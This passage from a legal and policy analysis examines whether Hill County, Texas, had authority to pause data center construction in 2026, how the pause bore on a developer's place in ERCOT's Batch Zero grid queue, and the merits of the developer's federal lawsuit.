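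No statute expressly gives Texas counties the power to pause construction, so Hill County would have had to rely on an implied power. Under Hollins, the lack of precedent is evidence against such a power. This reasoning counts against the first use of a power even when the power exists, and Hill County appears to have been the first Texas county to adopt a data center moratorium.

Some case law supports a broader view of county power. The Texas Supreme Court said in Canales that commissioners have "broad discretion" in using the powers they have. In Griffin, a later case, an appeals court cited Canales for the idea that judges should read grants of power to commissioners courts "broadly and liberally". Hill County could have used that language to argue for a wide reading of its road or drainage powers. But under Griffin, a court still needs a grant to interpret, and an appeals court's general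 approach would not override the Supreme Court's later rule in Hollins that reasonable doubt counts against the county.

### What counties can regulate

Texas counties have several powers over development outside cities, each under its own statute. These powers relate to all four subjects the order set out for study.

| Power | Statute | What a county can do | Does it imply a power to pause construction? |
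| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subdivision plats | Local Government Code, chapter 232 | Set road and drainage standards when an owner divides land | No |
| Roads | Transportation Code, chapter 251 and section 623.018 | Regulate traffic, loads and access to county roads | No, though it can restrict a project's use of the roads |
| Floodplains | Water Code, section 16.315 | Restrict building on land exposed to floods | Possibly, but only on that land |
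| Septic systems | Health and Safety Code, chapter 366 | Require permits and inspect systems | No |
| Fire codes | Local Government Code, chapter 233 | Adopt a fire code and require building permits under it | No |
| Nuisances | Health and Safety Code, chapter 343 | Act against listed hazards, such as rubbish and unsafe buildings | No |
| Public health | Health and Safety Code, section 121.003 | Enforce existing health laws | No |

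A plat is a map that shows how an owner will divide land into lots and any new streets. Approving plats gives county commissioners some control over drainage, and a developer who plans to supply the lots with groundwater from the site generally has to attach an engineer's statement that there is enough. But a county has only 30 days to decide on a complete application, and if it misses the deadline, the plat counts as approved. It would be odd for the chapter that sets this deadline to also imply that a county could pause construction for a year.

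Many data centers would not need a plat anyway. State law exempts an owner who divides land into lots of more than ten acres each without laying out streets. A company that buys whole tracts, as RCM Hill planned to do, might not divide the land at all.

The fire code statute has a similar deadline. A county can adopt a fire code if it has more than 250,000 people or borders a county that does. Hill County qualifies because it borders McLennan County, which had about 260,000 people at the 2020 census. Once a county has a code, commercial buildings constructed outside cities need a permit. The commissioners court must grant the permit within 30 days if the plans comply, and the plans are approved automatically if it does nothing. Adopting a code would have given Hill County the building permit it lacked and influence over fire safety, but no power to delay a compliant developer beyond the 30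 days.

The floodplain statute comes closest to allowing a pause. It lets local governments restrict development on land exposed to flood damage so that they can qualify for federal flood insurance. Hill County could have used it to refuse a building on the banks of a creek, and perhaps to pause construction there while engineers corrected a flood map. It could not have used the statute to pause construction across the whole county, because most of the county is well above flood level.

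Septic permits and nuisance law are even weaker support for a pause. A septic permit concerns a wastewater system, and nuisance law mostly deals with existing conditions. An unbuilt data center is not yet a nuisance, although it could become one.

Each of these powers would still be useful without a pause. A county can limit truck weights or review drainage plans while construction goes on elsewhere, and it can study its fire departments at any time. A pause would make some of this work easier, particularly if officials wanted to write standards before the first building went up, but Cureton's test requires more than convenience.

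The Legislature has also given some counties zoning powers in specific places, including Padre Island. It would not have needed to do so if counties' ordinary powers over roads and lots already implied control over land use.

### The law on city moratoriums

Chapter 212 of the Texas Local Government Code regulates city moratoriums. A city must justify a pause with written findings that new construction would cause a shortage of water, sewer, storm drainage or street capacity, or that there is a significant need for other public facilities, such as police and fire stations. For commercial property, the city can instead show that its existing rules would not protect public health, safety or welfare.

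A city must support its findings with evidence. If it cites a water shortage to justify a pause, for instance, it must summarize evidence of how close its system is to capacity and how much of that capacity it has already promised to new development. It must also limit the pause to the parts of the city where the shortage would occur. Hill County's order covered all of the county's unincorporated land.

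| Requirement | City under chapter 212 | Hill County's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public hearings | Two, at least 30 days apart | Nearly four hours of comment at one meeting |
| Final vote | Three-fourths of all members | Three of five |
| Maximum length | 90 days, or 180 with an extension | 12 months |
| Decision on a waiver | Within 10 days of a written request | No deadline, according to RCM Hill |

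Hill County would have failed the three-fourths voting requirement, which means four votes on a five-member body. After a city's moratorium expires, the city must wait two years before adopting another for the same harm, type of property or area.

Some of these limits were new. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2559* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025, about eight months before the Hill County vote. It introduced the three-fourths requirement, raised the minimum notice before a hearing from four days to 30, and increased the gap between the two readings of the ordinance from four days to 28. The House passed it 127-17 and the Senate 26-5.

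A city now needs at least 88 days from its first notice to its final vote, nearly as long as the initial 90-day pause. Before the bill, a temporary halt began five business days after the city published its notice. The bill removed that halt, so developers now have almost three months to file applications before the final vote, and the statute protects projects already in progress.

This law does not apply to counties, so they are not bound by its deadlines or its supermajority requirement. But a county still needs a grant of power to pause construction, and being exempt from this law does not give it one.

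In Hollins, the Texas Supreme Court considered whether officials could distribute ballot applications to voters who had not asked for them. The Election Code recognized that private groups could do this but did not mention officials, and the court thought the only fair inference was that officials had no such power. A judge could similarly infer that counties cannot adopt moratoriums, because the Legislature wrote detailed provisions for city moratoriums and none for counties.

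The comparison is imperfect because Chapter 212 is mostly a set of restrictions. A city "may not adopt" a moratorium unless it follows the required steps. The Legislature may have left counties out because it assumed they had no power to adopt moratoriums in the first place, or because it was thinking only about cities. Neither explanation helps the county. It is also hard to believe that legislators who had just tightened the rules for cities meant to let counties, which have weaker powers over land, adopt longer moratoriums by a bare majority.

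The statute might not have covered every data center even inside a city. It applies only to moratoriums on residential and commercial property, and its definition of commercial property excludes heavy industrial use. Provident's site in Hillsboro had heavy industrial zoning, so the statute probably would not have covered a city moratorium limited to such land. A home-rule city could then have tried to rely on its charter, but Hill County had no charter.

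### The attorney general's opinion on Franklin County

The solar opinion that Holmes cited on May 12 concerned Franklin County, in northeast Texas. The Texas Tribune reported that commissioners there had adopted a moratorium and later rescinded it. In February 2023 the county attorney, Landon Ramsay, asked the state attorney general whether the county could adopt and enforce one. He had already told the commissioners that they lacked the authority to do so.

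The Franklin County draft was broader than Hill County's order in some ways. It covered the operation of large solar farms as well as their construction, and it prohibited companies from testing whether a site was suitable. It also barred county officials from acting on any application connected with a solar farm, including road permits. Baker Botts' *Texas AG Provides Guidance on Local Efforts to Curb Solar Development* describes the draft as relying on the county's powers over roads and transportation.

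The Texas Attorney General's office answered this question in *Opinion No. AC-0003*, which provisional attorney general Angela Colmenero signed on August 16, 2023. The office found no statute specifically authorizing a county to impose a moratorium on a solar farm, so it considered whether the laws the county had cited could support one.

Colmenero accepted in the opinion that counties have substantial authority over their roads. They can make rules for road construction, require permits for driveways that connect to county roads, and set load limits if the Texas Department of Transportation agrees. A county can also require a bond to pay for damage from overweight trucks with its 90-day permits. Solar companies have to follow these rules too. But the Texas Supreme Court held in 2003 that a county's "general control" over roads covers only matters of public travel. Colmenero concluded that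 a court would probably strike down a moratorium based on road powers if it regulated more than road use.

Franklin County Commissioner Jerry Cooper had argued that the county could rely on public health law instead. Section 121.003 of the Health and Safety Code lets commissioners "enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health". Colmenero's office focused on the word "enforce", which means making people obey a law that already exists. The road statute lets counties "make and enforce" rules, so the Legislature evidently knew how to grant both powers, and in Section 121.003 it had granted only enforcement.

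That distinction is a serious problem for Hill County's order. Holcomb called the moratorium "a public health and public safety matter", as Lakelander reported, but the order created a new prohibition. To use section 121.003, the county would have had to identify an existing health law that the data centers were breaking.

The opinion also notes in a footnote that a moratorium is usually a temporary suspension of an existing system of licenses, permits or approvals. Ramsay had not identified any system that the Franklin County moratorium would suspend. Hill County had no building permits or zoning to suspend either, so its order prohibited construction that had previously required no permission.

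In the opinion, Colmenero's office considered only the road and health provisions and expressly declined to decide whether a county's other regulatory powers could support a moratorium. Hill County wanted to study drainage, groundwater and emergency response as well as roads, so the opinion did not fully answer its question. The county could have argued that its other powers were sufficient, but the statutes on plats, floodplains and fire codes do not support a moratorium, for the reasons above.

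An attorney general's opinion also does not bind a court, though judges may find it persuasive. It is legal advice from the state's lawyer, and most of Colmenero's conclusions were predictions of what a court would "likely" decide. In The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms, attorney general finds* (2023), Gary E. Smith, a lawyer for Franklin County residents who were suing to stop solar development, said such an opinion has "no legal effect whatsoever" and that a county could still enforce a properly drafted moratorium.

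Smith was right that the opinion was not binding, but his clients wanted to stop solar development, and good drafting cannot give a county a power it lacks. The opinion also relies on Hollins, which does bind Texas courts, so a judge who disregarded Colmenero's opinion would still have to apply the same test.

These opinions shape the advice that counties receive. The Texas Association of Counties' *Can a county adopt and enforce a moratorium regarding commercial solar projects?* (2024) answers "No". That is more definite than the opinion, which used the word "likely" and did not examine some powers, but it is sensible advice for a county that wants to avoid a lawsuit.

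### The best case for Hill County

Robert Paterson, the University of Texas land use professor, gave the most favorable expert view of the order. He told The Texas Tribune that Hill County was on "good grounds" legally because its moratorium had an end date and its leaders had said they needed to study possible risks to public health and safety. He also said it was unclear whether counties could adopt such moratoriums, because Texas lacked "a good test case".

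A lawyer for the county could have built on this by arguing that the power to set standards includes a short pause in construction. Hill County had duties involving roads, drainage and fire safety, but it had never dealt with a data center as large as Project Aquila and did not know what standards one would need. Once a campus was built, it would be too late to change the drainage or the access roads, so standards set then would be much less useful.

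Courts in several other states have accepted similar arguments from local governments with zoning powers. They reason that the power to plan would mean little if developers could rush to build before officials finished the plan. Hill County had no zoning power for a pause to protect. It could set rules for roads and new subdivisions, but it could not decide whether a particular farm could be used for a data center.

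The order's length and breadth also weaken the argument. It stopped every covered project for up to a year, even one that needed no plat, stood outside any floodplain and used roads that could carry its trucks. It is hard to call such a pause indispensable to plat review or road maintenance. The county might have had a better chance with a pause of a few weeks while it adopted a fire code.

Paterson's two points mostly concern whether the pause was reasonable. An end date reduces the burden on landowners, and a real need for study makes the decision look less arbitrary. Both could matter to RCM Hill's separate claims for compensation and due process. But even a temporary act needs a source of authority. Hollins had a public health argument during a pandemic that had already killed more than 200,000 Americans, yet the Texas Supreme Court decided the case on the powers in the Election Code,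 without judging whether the mailing was good policy.

Hill County could have tried to distinguish Hollins. When the court rejected the mass mailing, it relied on the Election Code, which is long and detailed and requires officials to run elections uniformly across the state. Texas has no comparable code for construction outside cities, so a county that tries something new is less likely to disrupt a statewide system. This difference is probably the county's best answer, but the justices did not limit the rule about doubt to elections, and they took it from Foster, a case about cemetery debt.

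Paterson was right that no Texas court had decided whether a county may pause construction, but the uncertainty favored the developers. Under Foster, if the question is still open after a judge has examined the statutes, the county loses.

RCM Hill said it was difficult, if not impossible, to conceive of a "colorable argument" for the moratorium. That goes too far, since one can at least argue for a short pause tied to a specific county rule. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), written for investors and developers, more cautiously called the question of county authority "perhaps the strongest line of attack" on county regulation in Texas.

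A narrower order might have survived. With the state's agreement, Hill County could have limited heavy loads on a weak county bridge. It could also have required a bond from a company seeking a county permit for overweight trucks, or adopted a fire code and refused permits for plans that did not comply. These measures could have delayed a badly prepared developer by weeks or months. But many residents wanted to stop even a company willing to pay for the roads and meet the code, and these measures would not have done that.

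The state could also have gone to court. State Senator Paul Bettencourt had already asked the attorney general to investigate any county that passed a moratorium. Hollins made it easier for the state to get a temporary order in such a lawsuit. The lower courts in that case had refused to stop the mailing temporarily, and the appeals court did so because the state had not proved it would suffer harm. The Texas Supreme Court held that the state does not have to prove any further injury when a local official probably lacks the power to act. A Texas judge could therefore have suspended Hill County's pause long before a trial.

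RCM Hill's lawsuit came closest to testing the question, but it ended before any judge decided whether the county had the power it claimed. Even a victory for RCM Hill would not have settled the question statewide, because the company sued in federal court. A federal judge would have had to predict how the Texas Supreme Court would interpret Texas law, and state courts could have disagreed.

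## How the pause threatened a project's place in the power queue

A one-year pause could delay a developer by more than a year because ERCOT was about to study large power projects across the state together. A project that missed the July 2026 deadlines would have to wait for a later study. RCM Hill told the federal court that the pause would force Project Aquila out. The company had reason to worry, but it overstated the risk, because the rule it relied on set a condition for a class of projects that, by the company's own account, did not include Aquila. The county also repealed the pause five weeks before the first deadline. Whether Aquila got into the study is not public.

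### Why ERCOT changed the process

A developer that wants a large grid connection starts with the local transmission company, which for Project Aquila was Lone Star. Under the old process, that company studied each project separately and sent the results to ERCOT for approval. A steady-state study checks whether the new user would overload lines or transformers, including after another line fails. A stability study checks whether the grid would recover from a sudden disturbance. Engineers also calculate short-circuit currents to choose strong enough circuit breakers.

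RCM Hill signed its study agreement in April 2025 and prepaid $183,000. A consultant delivered the steady-state report that August, but the company did not get formal notice of ERCOT's approval until the day of the county's vote, almost nine months later.

Separate studies work badly when many projects need the same lines. In each study, engineers have to assume which neighboring projects will go ahead, and they may have to redo it when one joins or drops out. In its *PUCT Report* (2026), which contains the final Batch Zero rule, the grid operator ERCOT blames "repeated restudies" and a growing backlog for long delays. ERCOT had designed the old process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025 (Cobler, 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). By June 2026 the queue had reached 438,000 MW, more than five times the grid's record demand (ERCOT, 2026, *New Batch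 Connection Process for Large Electricity Users*).

Some developers request power in several places but plan to build in only one. In 2025, the Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which required the Public Utility Commission, the state agency that oversees ERCOT, to set standards for connecting large users. The commission's standards, written in a proceeding called Project 58481, require developers to disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or drop the project. ERCOT included a draft of these standards in its plans for Batch Zero. RCM Hill says it made its disclosures on February 17, 2026.

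The Batch Zero rule, Planning Guide Revision Request 145 (PGRR 145), covers new users of 75 MW or more. ERCOT's board approved it on June 2 and the commission on June 18. Projects that don't qualify cannot connect until ERCOT considers them in a future study.

### The three classes of project

ERCOT sorts projects into three classes:

- **Base load** covers users already running and projects far enough along for ERCOT to treat their demand as settled. ERCOT does not study that demand again.
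- **Studied load** covers projects that qualify for the joint study but have no settled claim to capacity. ERCOT decides how much power each can have in each year from 2028 to 2032.
- **Load not included** has to wait for a later batch.

Studied load is a much weaker position than base load. Suppose ERCOT found that the grid could supply Aquila with 80 MW in 2028, 400 MW in 2029, 300 MW in 2030, 700 MW in 2031 and the full 1,235 MW in 2032. Under the rule, a project's allocation cannot fall from one year to the next, so ERCOT would cut the 2029 figure to 300 MW. It would also cut the 2028 figure to zero, because a project this size gets nothing in a year when its allocation is below 100 MW. Aquila would have a place in Batch Zero but would not get its full power until 2032.

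A project can qualify as base load in seven ways, but most are for users already running or projects in earlier grid plans. Only two look plausible for Aquila. The table compares their main conditions with those for studied load.

| Condition | Base load, customer route | Base load, local approval route | Studied load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid studies | Complete and still valid | Complete and still valid | One approved study can be enough |
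| Land | Lease, deed or purchase contract | Lease, deed or purchase contract | Any of these, or an option |
| Customer | The developer itself, or a customer signed for at least five years | None needed | None needed |
| Construction | Long-lead equipment ordered, grid connection work authorized | Contracts for the whole project and its substation | None needed |
| Discretionary approvals | Report on progress | Hold all of them, or show that none is required | Report on progress |
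| Deposit for grid upgrades | Depends on the upgrades, can be zero | Depends on the upgrades, can be zero | $50,000 per MW |

RCM Hill had not announced a tenant, so the customer route was probably closed to it. The local approval route required a binding contract with a general contractor for the whole data center. In its complaint, the company lists its progress in detail but does not mention such a contract. It does say that ERCOT's approval of its two studies made Aquila eligible as studied load.

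Aquila also had a design problem. Under the rule, certain grid faults must not disconnect more than 1,000 MW of a project's demand at once. At 1,235 MW, Aquila would need a connection that kept part of the campus running after such a fault.

### The $61.75 million deposit

To enter Batch Zero as studied load, RCM Hill had to post a deposit based on Aquila's peak demand:

1,235 MW × $50,000 per MW = $61,750,000

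The deposit was more than 60 times the nearly $1 million the company says it had spent on the project. Instead of cash, a utility could accept a letter of credit from a highly rated bank or a guarantee from a corporation with an investment-grade credit rating, but a small developer would still have needed a wealthy backer. Lone Star or Hilco had to confirm the deposit to ERCOT by July 24.

RCM Hill called the deposit "partially refundable". State regulators reduced the nonrefundable fees when they approved the rule in June, according to *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026).

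The pause could do serious damage even if it never affected Aquila's eligibility. RCM Hill says investors and lenders were very interested in funding the deposit before May 12, but their interest "collapsed" when it told them about the moratorium. It says talks with possible tenants also stopped. The company is the only source for this and had an obvious reason to make the damage sound severe, but its account is easy to believe because few lenders would put up $61.75 million for a data center that the county had just barred from starting construction.

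### Brassell's letter and the approval rule

To use the local approval route, a developer had to attest, in a notarized statement, that it had every discretionary approval local government required at the site. ERCOT gave zoning and special use permits as examples. If no such approval was required, the developer had to attest to that and explain why. ERCOT could ask for evidence and remove a project from Batch Zero if the statement was materially false.

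RCM Hill could attest that Aquila needed no discretionary approval, citing Brassell's letter about the lack of zoning and building permits. The septic permit he mentioned was unlikely to count as discretionary.

The passage of the letter quoted in the company's complaint does not mention data centers, although the company describes the letter as confirmation that its data center did not need county approval. Brassell also did not promise that the rules would stay the same. The letter was good evidence of what the county required when he signed it, which was all the attestation needed.

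The moratorium removed that basis, because the waiver that Aquila now needed was a discretionary approval.

RCM Hill might still have attested that no approval was required because the moratorium was void, citing the county attorney's advice. But it would have been swearing to a legal conclusion no judge had reached, and Aquila could have lost its place in Batch Zero if ERCOT disagreed. A lender would probably have wanted a court ruling or a repeal first.

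### Where the company's argument was weak

RCM Hill told the court that without the attestation, ERCOT would have to remove Aquila from Batch Zero altogether. The rule's text does not support this. The attestation was a condition of one route to base load, but RCM Hill said Aquila had qualified as studied load.

The rule also lets ERCOT include a project as studied load if it has complete, valid studies but fails another condition for base load, such as the attestation, as long as it meets the requirements for studied load. ERCOT's approval of either of Aquila's studies was enough to meet the study requirement.

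To support its argument, RCM Hill quoted ERCOT's rule as excluding any project that does not meet the "requirements described", followed by an ellipsis. In ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026), which contains the draft endorsed by an industry committee on May 19, the sentence continues "in Section 9.2.1.1 or 9.2.1.2". The first section covers base load and contains the attestation. The second covers studied load and does not. The omitted words therefore identify the route RCM Hill said it was using.

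The company cited a slightly earlier draft, from May 15. ERCOT's summary of the later changes mentions only the method for judging older studies, so the May 15 draft very probably had the same two sets of conditions. The final rule kept them.

The complaint can be read more generously. RCM Hill also wrote that it risked losing "base-load eligibility", so it may have hoped to move up to the better class before July. In that case, the pause could have prevented it from securing a firmer claim to power, though it would have kept its place in Batch Zero. The rule was also still a draft when the company sued on May 27, so a cautious developer might have prepared for stricter terms.

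The moratorium would still have had some effect on Aquila even as studied load. RCM Hill had to give its utility a notarized account of its plans, timing and progress on discretionary approvals. If the pause was still in force in July, the company would presumably have had to disclose that it needed a waiver. The disclosure could have alarmed a utility or an investor, but the rule did not make it a reason to exclude the project.

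### ERCOT's deadlines and the county's dates

The company's deadlines fell soon after the county's vote, and ERCOT's *Assessing The Grid* (2026) warns that missed submissions would get no extensions.

| Date | Hill County | ERCOT and Project Aquila |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12, 2026 | Commissioners adopt the pause | RCM Hill learns that ERCOT has approved its studies |
| May 27 | RCM Hill sues | Rule still in draft |
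| June 4 | Commissioners repeal the pause | 36 days left before the first deadline |
| June 18 | No pause | State regulators approve the rule |
| July 10 | No pause | Developers' attestations and technical models due |
| July 24 | No pause | Utilities' complete packages due, with confirmation of deposits |
| August 7 | No pause | ERCOT due to classify projects, but postpones |
| April 9, 2027 | The pause could still have been in force | Results of the joint study due under the original schedule |
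| May 12, 2027 | The pause would have expired by about now | Developers signing connection agreements under the original schedule |

The timing of the pause mattered more than its length. A pause of two or three months that covered July 2026 could have hurt a project's place in the queue as much as a year-long one. The actual pause lasted 23 days and ended before RCM Hill had to submit any of the July documents.

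But the company still lost fundraising time. After the repeal, it had 50 days to secure the deposit and persuade investors that the county would not impose another moratorium. It is unclear whether the investors who had pulled back returned.

### How long the delay might have been

RCM Hill said in its complaint that removal from Batch Zero would delay approval by "a year or more", and also warned of a "roughly two-year delay" in getting power to the site. Lakelander reported only the longer figure. The two forecasts can be compatible, since a project may wait for new power lines after ERCOT approves it, but the company did not show how it reached either one.

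The shorter forecast is reasonable for a project that missed Batch Zero. ERCOT originally planned to finish the joint study by April 9, 2027, about nine months after developers' documents were due. LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process* (2026), an unofficial tracker, gives June 2027 as a possible start for the next batch. If that batch's study also took nine months, its results would arrive around March 2028, almost a year after the first batch's.

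A two-year delay would require another cause, such as a late start to the second batch or a shortage of capacity after Batch Zero projects took their share. Both are plausible. New high-voltage lines can take years to build, so a project in the second batch might wait much longer for power than for its study.

If the pause had not affected the project's place in the queue, it would have delayed RCM Hill by at most about a year. The delay might have been shorter, because studied load could not connect before January 2028 anyway. The company could have spent part of the pause on design, financing and finding a tenant.

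### What happened to Batch Zero

By July 28, 2026, projects totaling about 205,000 MW were eligible for Batch Zero, according to ERCOT (2026). That is 2.4 times the record demand on the Texas grid. About 114,000 MW of that total came from 127 projects that could enter only as studied load, and Aquila would make up about 1 percent of that group's load.

ERCOT had already turned away 315 projects because they had no qualifying study. It excluded another 47, totaling about 20,000 MW, because their developers had not submitted the required technical model by July 10. These exclusions support RCM Hill's view that the deadlines were serious and show how valuable its two approved studies were.

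Then, on August 3, Governor Abbott ordered an audit that led ERCOT to postpone its August 7 classifications for all projects. ERCOT could not advance any more data centers until it had checked them, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). State regulators excused ERCOT from its deadline, and ERCOT aimed to file its audit report on December 10, Utility Dive (2026) reported.

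The state's halt had lasted about four months by early December, longer than Hill County's 23-day pause. But it posed less risk to any one developer's place in the queue, because it held up every data center in Batch Zero together. Hill County's pause could have left Aquila behind projects in other counties.

On September 3, ERCOT told utilities how it had provisionally classified each project. A project's inclusion could still depend on passing the audit, correcting a technical model or getting an exception from state regulators, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that developers who failed the checks or did not respond would lose their places.

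### Whether Project Aquila got in

ERCOT treats information about individual customers as confidential, and neither ERCOT nor RCM Hill has announced how ERCOT classified Aquila. The project met at least two of the main conditions for studied load. Its grid studies had been approved, and its contracts to buy land were sufficient even though RCM Hill had not completed the purchases.

The deposit was probably the hardest remaining condition. RCM Hill had to find $61.75 million in security by July 24, only weeks after telling a court that its funding sources had lost interest. Without the deposit, Aquila would have missed Batch Zero even though the county had repealed the pause in time.

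RCM Hill dropped its lawsuit in July for $100,000 in attorney fees. This is slight evidence that the pause had not made Aquila lose its place in the queue, since a company that had just lost a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have had good reason to demand more. But RCM Hill may have settled before it knew whether it could raise the deposit, or because it thought its legal case was too uncertain to pursue.

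## The $100 million lawsuit

On May 13, 2026, the day after the vote, RCM Hill demanded in writing that the commissioners court repeal the moratorium by May 20. The commissioners did not, and on May 27 the company filed a 64-page complaint in federal court in Waco. The case, *RCM Hill, LLC v. Hill County* (No. 6:26-cv-00340), went to Judge Christopher R. Wolfe.

The defendants were the county and the three members who had voted for the pause, Brassell, Holcomb and Crumpton. The docket summary in Law360's *RCM Hill, LLC v. Hill County et al* (2026) lists the suit as "Condemnation", the legal term for a government acquiring private property. But RCM Hill's best argument was that the county had no power to adopt the pause. A judge could have voided the order on that ground without deciding whether the county owed any compensation.

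| Count | Against | Claim | What RCM Hill wanted | How strong it looked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All defendants | The county had no power to adopt the pause | A ruling that the order was void, and a ban on enforcing it | Strong |
| 2 | The three officials | They had no power to vote for the pause or enforce it | The same, aimed at the officials | Strong, but mostly repeats count 1 |
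| 3 | The county | The pause took property without payment (U.S. Constitution) | Compensation | Weak |
| 4 | All defendants | The pause was arbitrary and the process unfair (U.S. Constitution) | Damages and court orders | Fairly weak; very weak for damages from the officials |
| 5 | The county | The pause took or damaged property without payment (Texas Constitution) | Compensation | Weak, though Texas law leaves more room |
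| 6 | All defendants | The pause was arbitrary and the process unfair (Texas Constitution) | Court orders | Uncertain |
| 7 | The county | The pause impaired contracts and was retroactive (Texas Constitution) | Court orders | Weak |

RCM Hill also sought a preliminary injunction to suspend the pause during the case. Part of the injunction would have stopped the county from using the pause as a reason not to confirm that it had no zoning or building permits. The company could then have kept using that confirmation in its application for grid capacity.

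For counts 4 and 6, RCM Hill relied heavily on the officials' own remarks that the pause was illegal, but a local government does not violate the federal guarantee of due process every time it breaks state law. The company would have had to show that the decision was irrational or shocking, and wanting time to study roads and groundwater is neither. Governments also don't usually have to give each affected owner a hearing before adopting a general rule. Count 7 had a simpler problem, which was that the order did not change the land contracts. RCM Hill could still buy the land, but the order restricted what it could build there.

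### Where the $100 million came from

RCM Hill asked the court for compensation but left the amount for a judge or jury to decide. The $100 million figure comes from an earlier passage in the lawsuit, where RCM Hill warned that the pause exposed the county, and ultimately its taxpayers, to liability "in excess of $100 million". Elsewhere it warned of losses in the hundreds of millions. It did not show how it calculated either figure.

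Its land figures explain part of the total:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract price | 800 acres × $100,000 | $80 million |
| Appraised value | 800 acres × $7,100 | $5.7 million |
| Difference | 800 acres × $92,900 | $74.3 million |
| RCM Hill's spending so far | Company's statement | Nearly $1 million |
| Liability it named | Not explained | More than $100 million |

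The amount RCM Hill had spent is uncertain, because it gave the figure as both nearly $1 million and "more than $800,000" in the same complaint. Even at the higher figure, the liability it named was more than 100 times its spending.

The $74.3 million is a poor measure of the company's loss. RCM Hill had not paid the $80 million. It argued that its contracts were now worth "less than zero" because they committed it to buying farmland for far more than the land was worth. That would be right if the company had to complete the purchases. But buyers of development land often negotiate a right to withdraw and lose only a deposit, and RCM Hill did not describe its exit terms in the complaint. If it could withdraw, most of the fall in land value was a loss to the four owners, who would have lost their sales.

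Even if the full $74.3 million counts as a loss, more than $25 million of the $100 million must be for something else, presumably lost profits on a campus with no announced tenant.

The calculation also treats a temporary pause as permanent. One way to value a temporary loss is by the return the property would have earned during that time. At an illustrative 10 percent a year, $74.3 million would earn $7.4 million in a full year and about $470,000 in the 23 days of the pause. The company could have claimed much more if it could show that the pause had made Aquila lose its place in Batch Zero.

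### Why RCM Hill sued three officials by name

RCM Hill acknowledged in its complaint that courts usually dismiss claims against officials in their official capacity when the government is also a defendant, because the two claims are practically the same. It said it had named the three officials anyway because they had "egregiously, intentionally, and consciously disregarded" their oaths and the law.

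RCM Hill also had a practical reason to name the officials, because doing so gave it a second route to an order against enforcement of the moratorium. Governmental immunity can block some state-law claims against a Texas county, but Texas courts allow suits to stop officials from acting beyond their powers. Such an order would not have cost Brassell, Holcomb or Crumpton any money.

Count 4 sought damages from them as individuals. They had a strong defense, absolute legislative immunity, which protects lawmakers from damages for their legislative acts. In *Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that this immunity covers local lawmakers sued under section 1983, the federal civil rights statute that RCM Hill used.

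In that case, the city of Fall River, Massachusetts, had abolished a department whose only employee was its administrator, Janet Scott-Harris. A jury found that the mayor and a council member had acted partly because she had made a complaint protected by the First Amendment. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict against both, holding that a council member's vote for an ordinance and a mayor's signing of it are legislative acts, whatever the motive. Brassell's tie-breaking vote therefore probably had the same protection as the two commissioners' votes, even though a county judge also has executive duties.

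RCM Hill tried to avoid this by calling the vote "ministerial", meaning the law left the officials no choice. The company argued that because the county had no power to adopt a pause, the officials had a duty to vote no. It could also have cited a nineteenth-century treatise, which Thomas quoted, that described lawmakers as immune for ordinances "within their authority". But if immunity disappeared whenever a law turned out to be invalid, it would mainly protect lawmakers whose laws were valid, who need it least. RCM Hill conceded that legislative immunity "may protect" the three for their votes.

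Enforcement is not a legislative act, so if Brassell had sent deputies to a building site, he would have had to rely on qualified immunity, a weaker protection that fails when an official violates a clearly established right.

Nahmod Law (2013), a blog on section 1983, explains that an official with legislative immunity is dismissed from the case even if every allegation is true. The county had no such immunity and could have owed damages for the same vote. KXXV's headline about a "$100 million lawsuit filed against county judge, commissioners" was therefore misleading about who was likely to pay.

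### The takings argument

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts apply this to regulations as well as physical seizures if a rule restricts property severely enough. RCM Hill's argument had four steps:

1. Its land contracts, deposits and eligibility for Batch Zero were property.
2. The pause took that property by blocking the only use that justified paying $100,000 an acre.
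3. The right to compensation arose on May 12, when the county adopted the pause, and the company could go straight to federal court.
4. The county had to pay even if the taking was temporary, and repealing the pause would not cancel the debt.

The last two steps rest on well-established law. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court let owners sue in federal court as soon as a local government takes property without paying. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), it held that if a government's rule takes all use of a property, the government must pay for the period of the taking, even if it later withdraws the rule. But neither decision helps determine whether a particular rule is a taking. After the Supreme Court sent *First English* back to them, the California courts found no taking.

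One of RCM Hill's two theories of a taking came from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), under which a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is automatically a taking. This theory fails on the company's own figures. It said the land would still be worth around $7,100 an acre for farming, a loss of about 93 percent, and the Supreme Court has said that even a 95 percent loss would not trigger the automatic rule. RCM Hill replied that a data center was the only viable use "at the contracted prices". That is true, but a buyer's agreement to pay a high price doesn't make a partial loss total.

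The other theory came from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal failed to win compensation after the city refused to let it build an office tower on top. Courts using this test weigh three main factors, and RCM Hill had something to say on each:

| Factor | For RCM Hill | For Hill County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic impact | The land was worth far less without a data center | The use would return within a year |
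| Reasonable expectations backed by investment | The county had confirmed that it had no zoning or building permits | The company had spent about 1 percent of the land price |
| Character of the government's action | Officials knew the order was probably illegal, and it singled out data centers | It applied across the county, covered power plants and batteries too, and took nobody's land |

The county could not have won simply by saying that it had acted for public health and safety. The Texas Supreme Court rejected that defense in a 2025 opinion by Justice Jeffrey Boyd, *The Commons of Lake Houston, Ltd. v. City of Houston, Texas*. Houston had raised the required height of new foundations after Hurricane Harvey, and a developer said the change had made 557 of its 669 lots unbuildable. The court let the developer's claim proceed without deciding whether there had been a taking.

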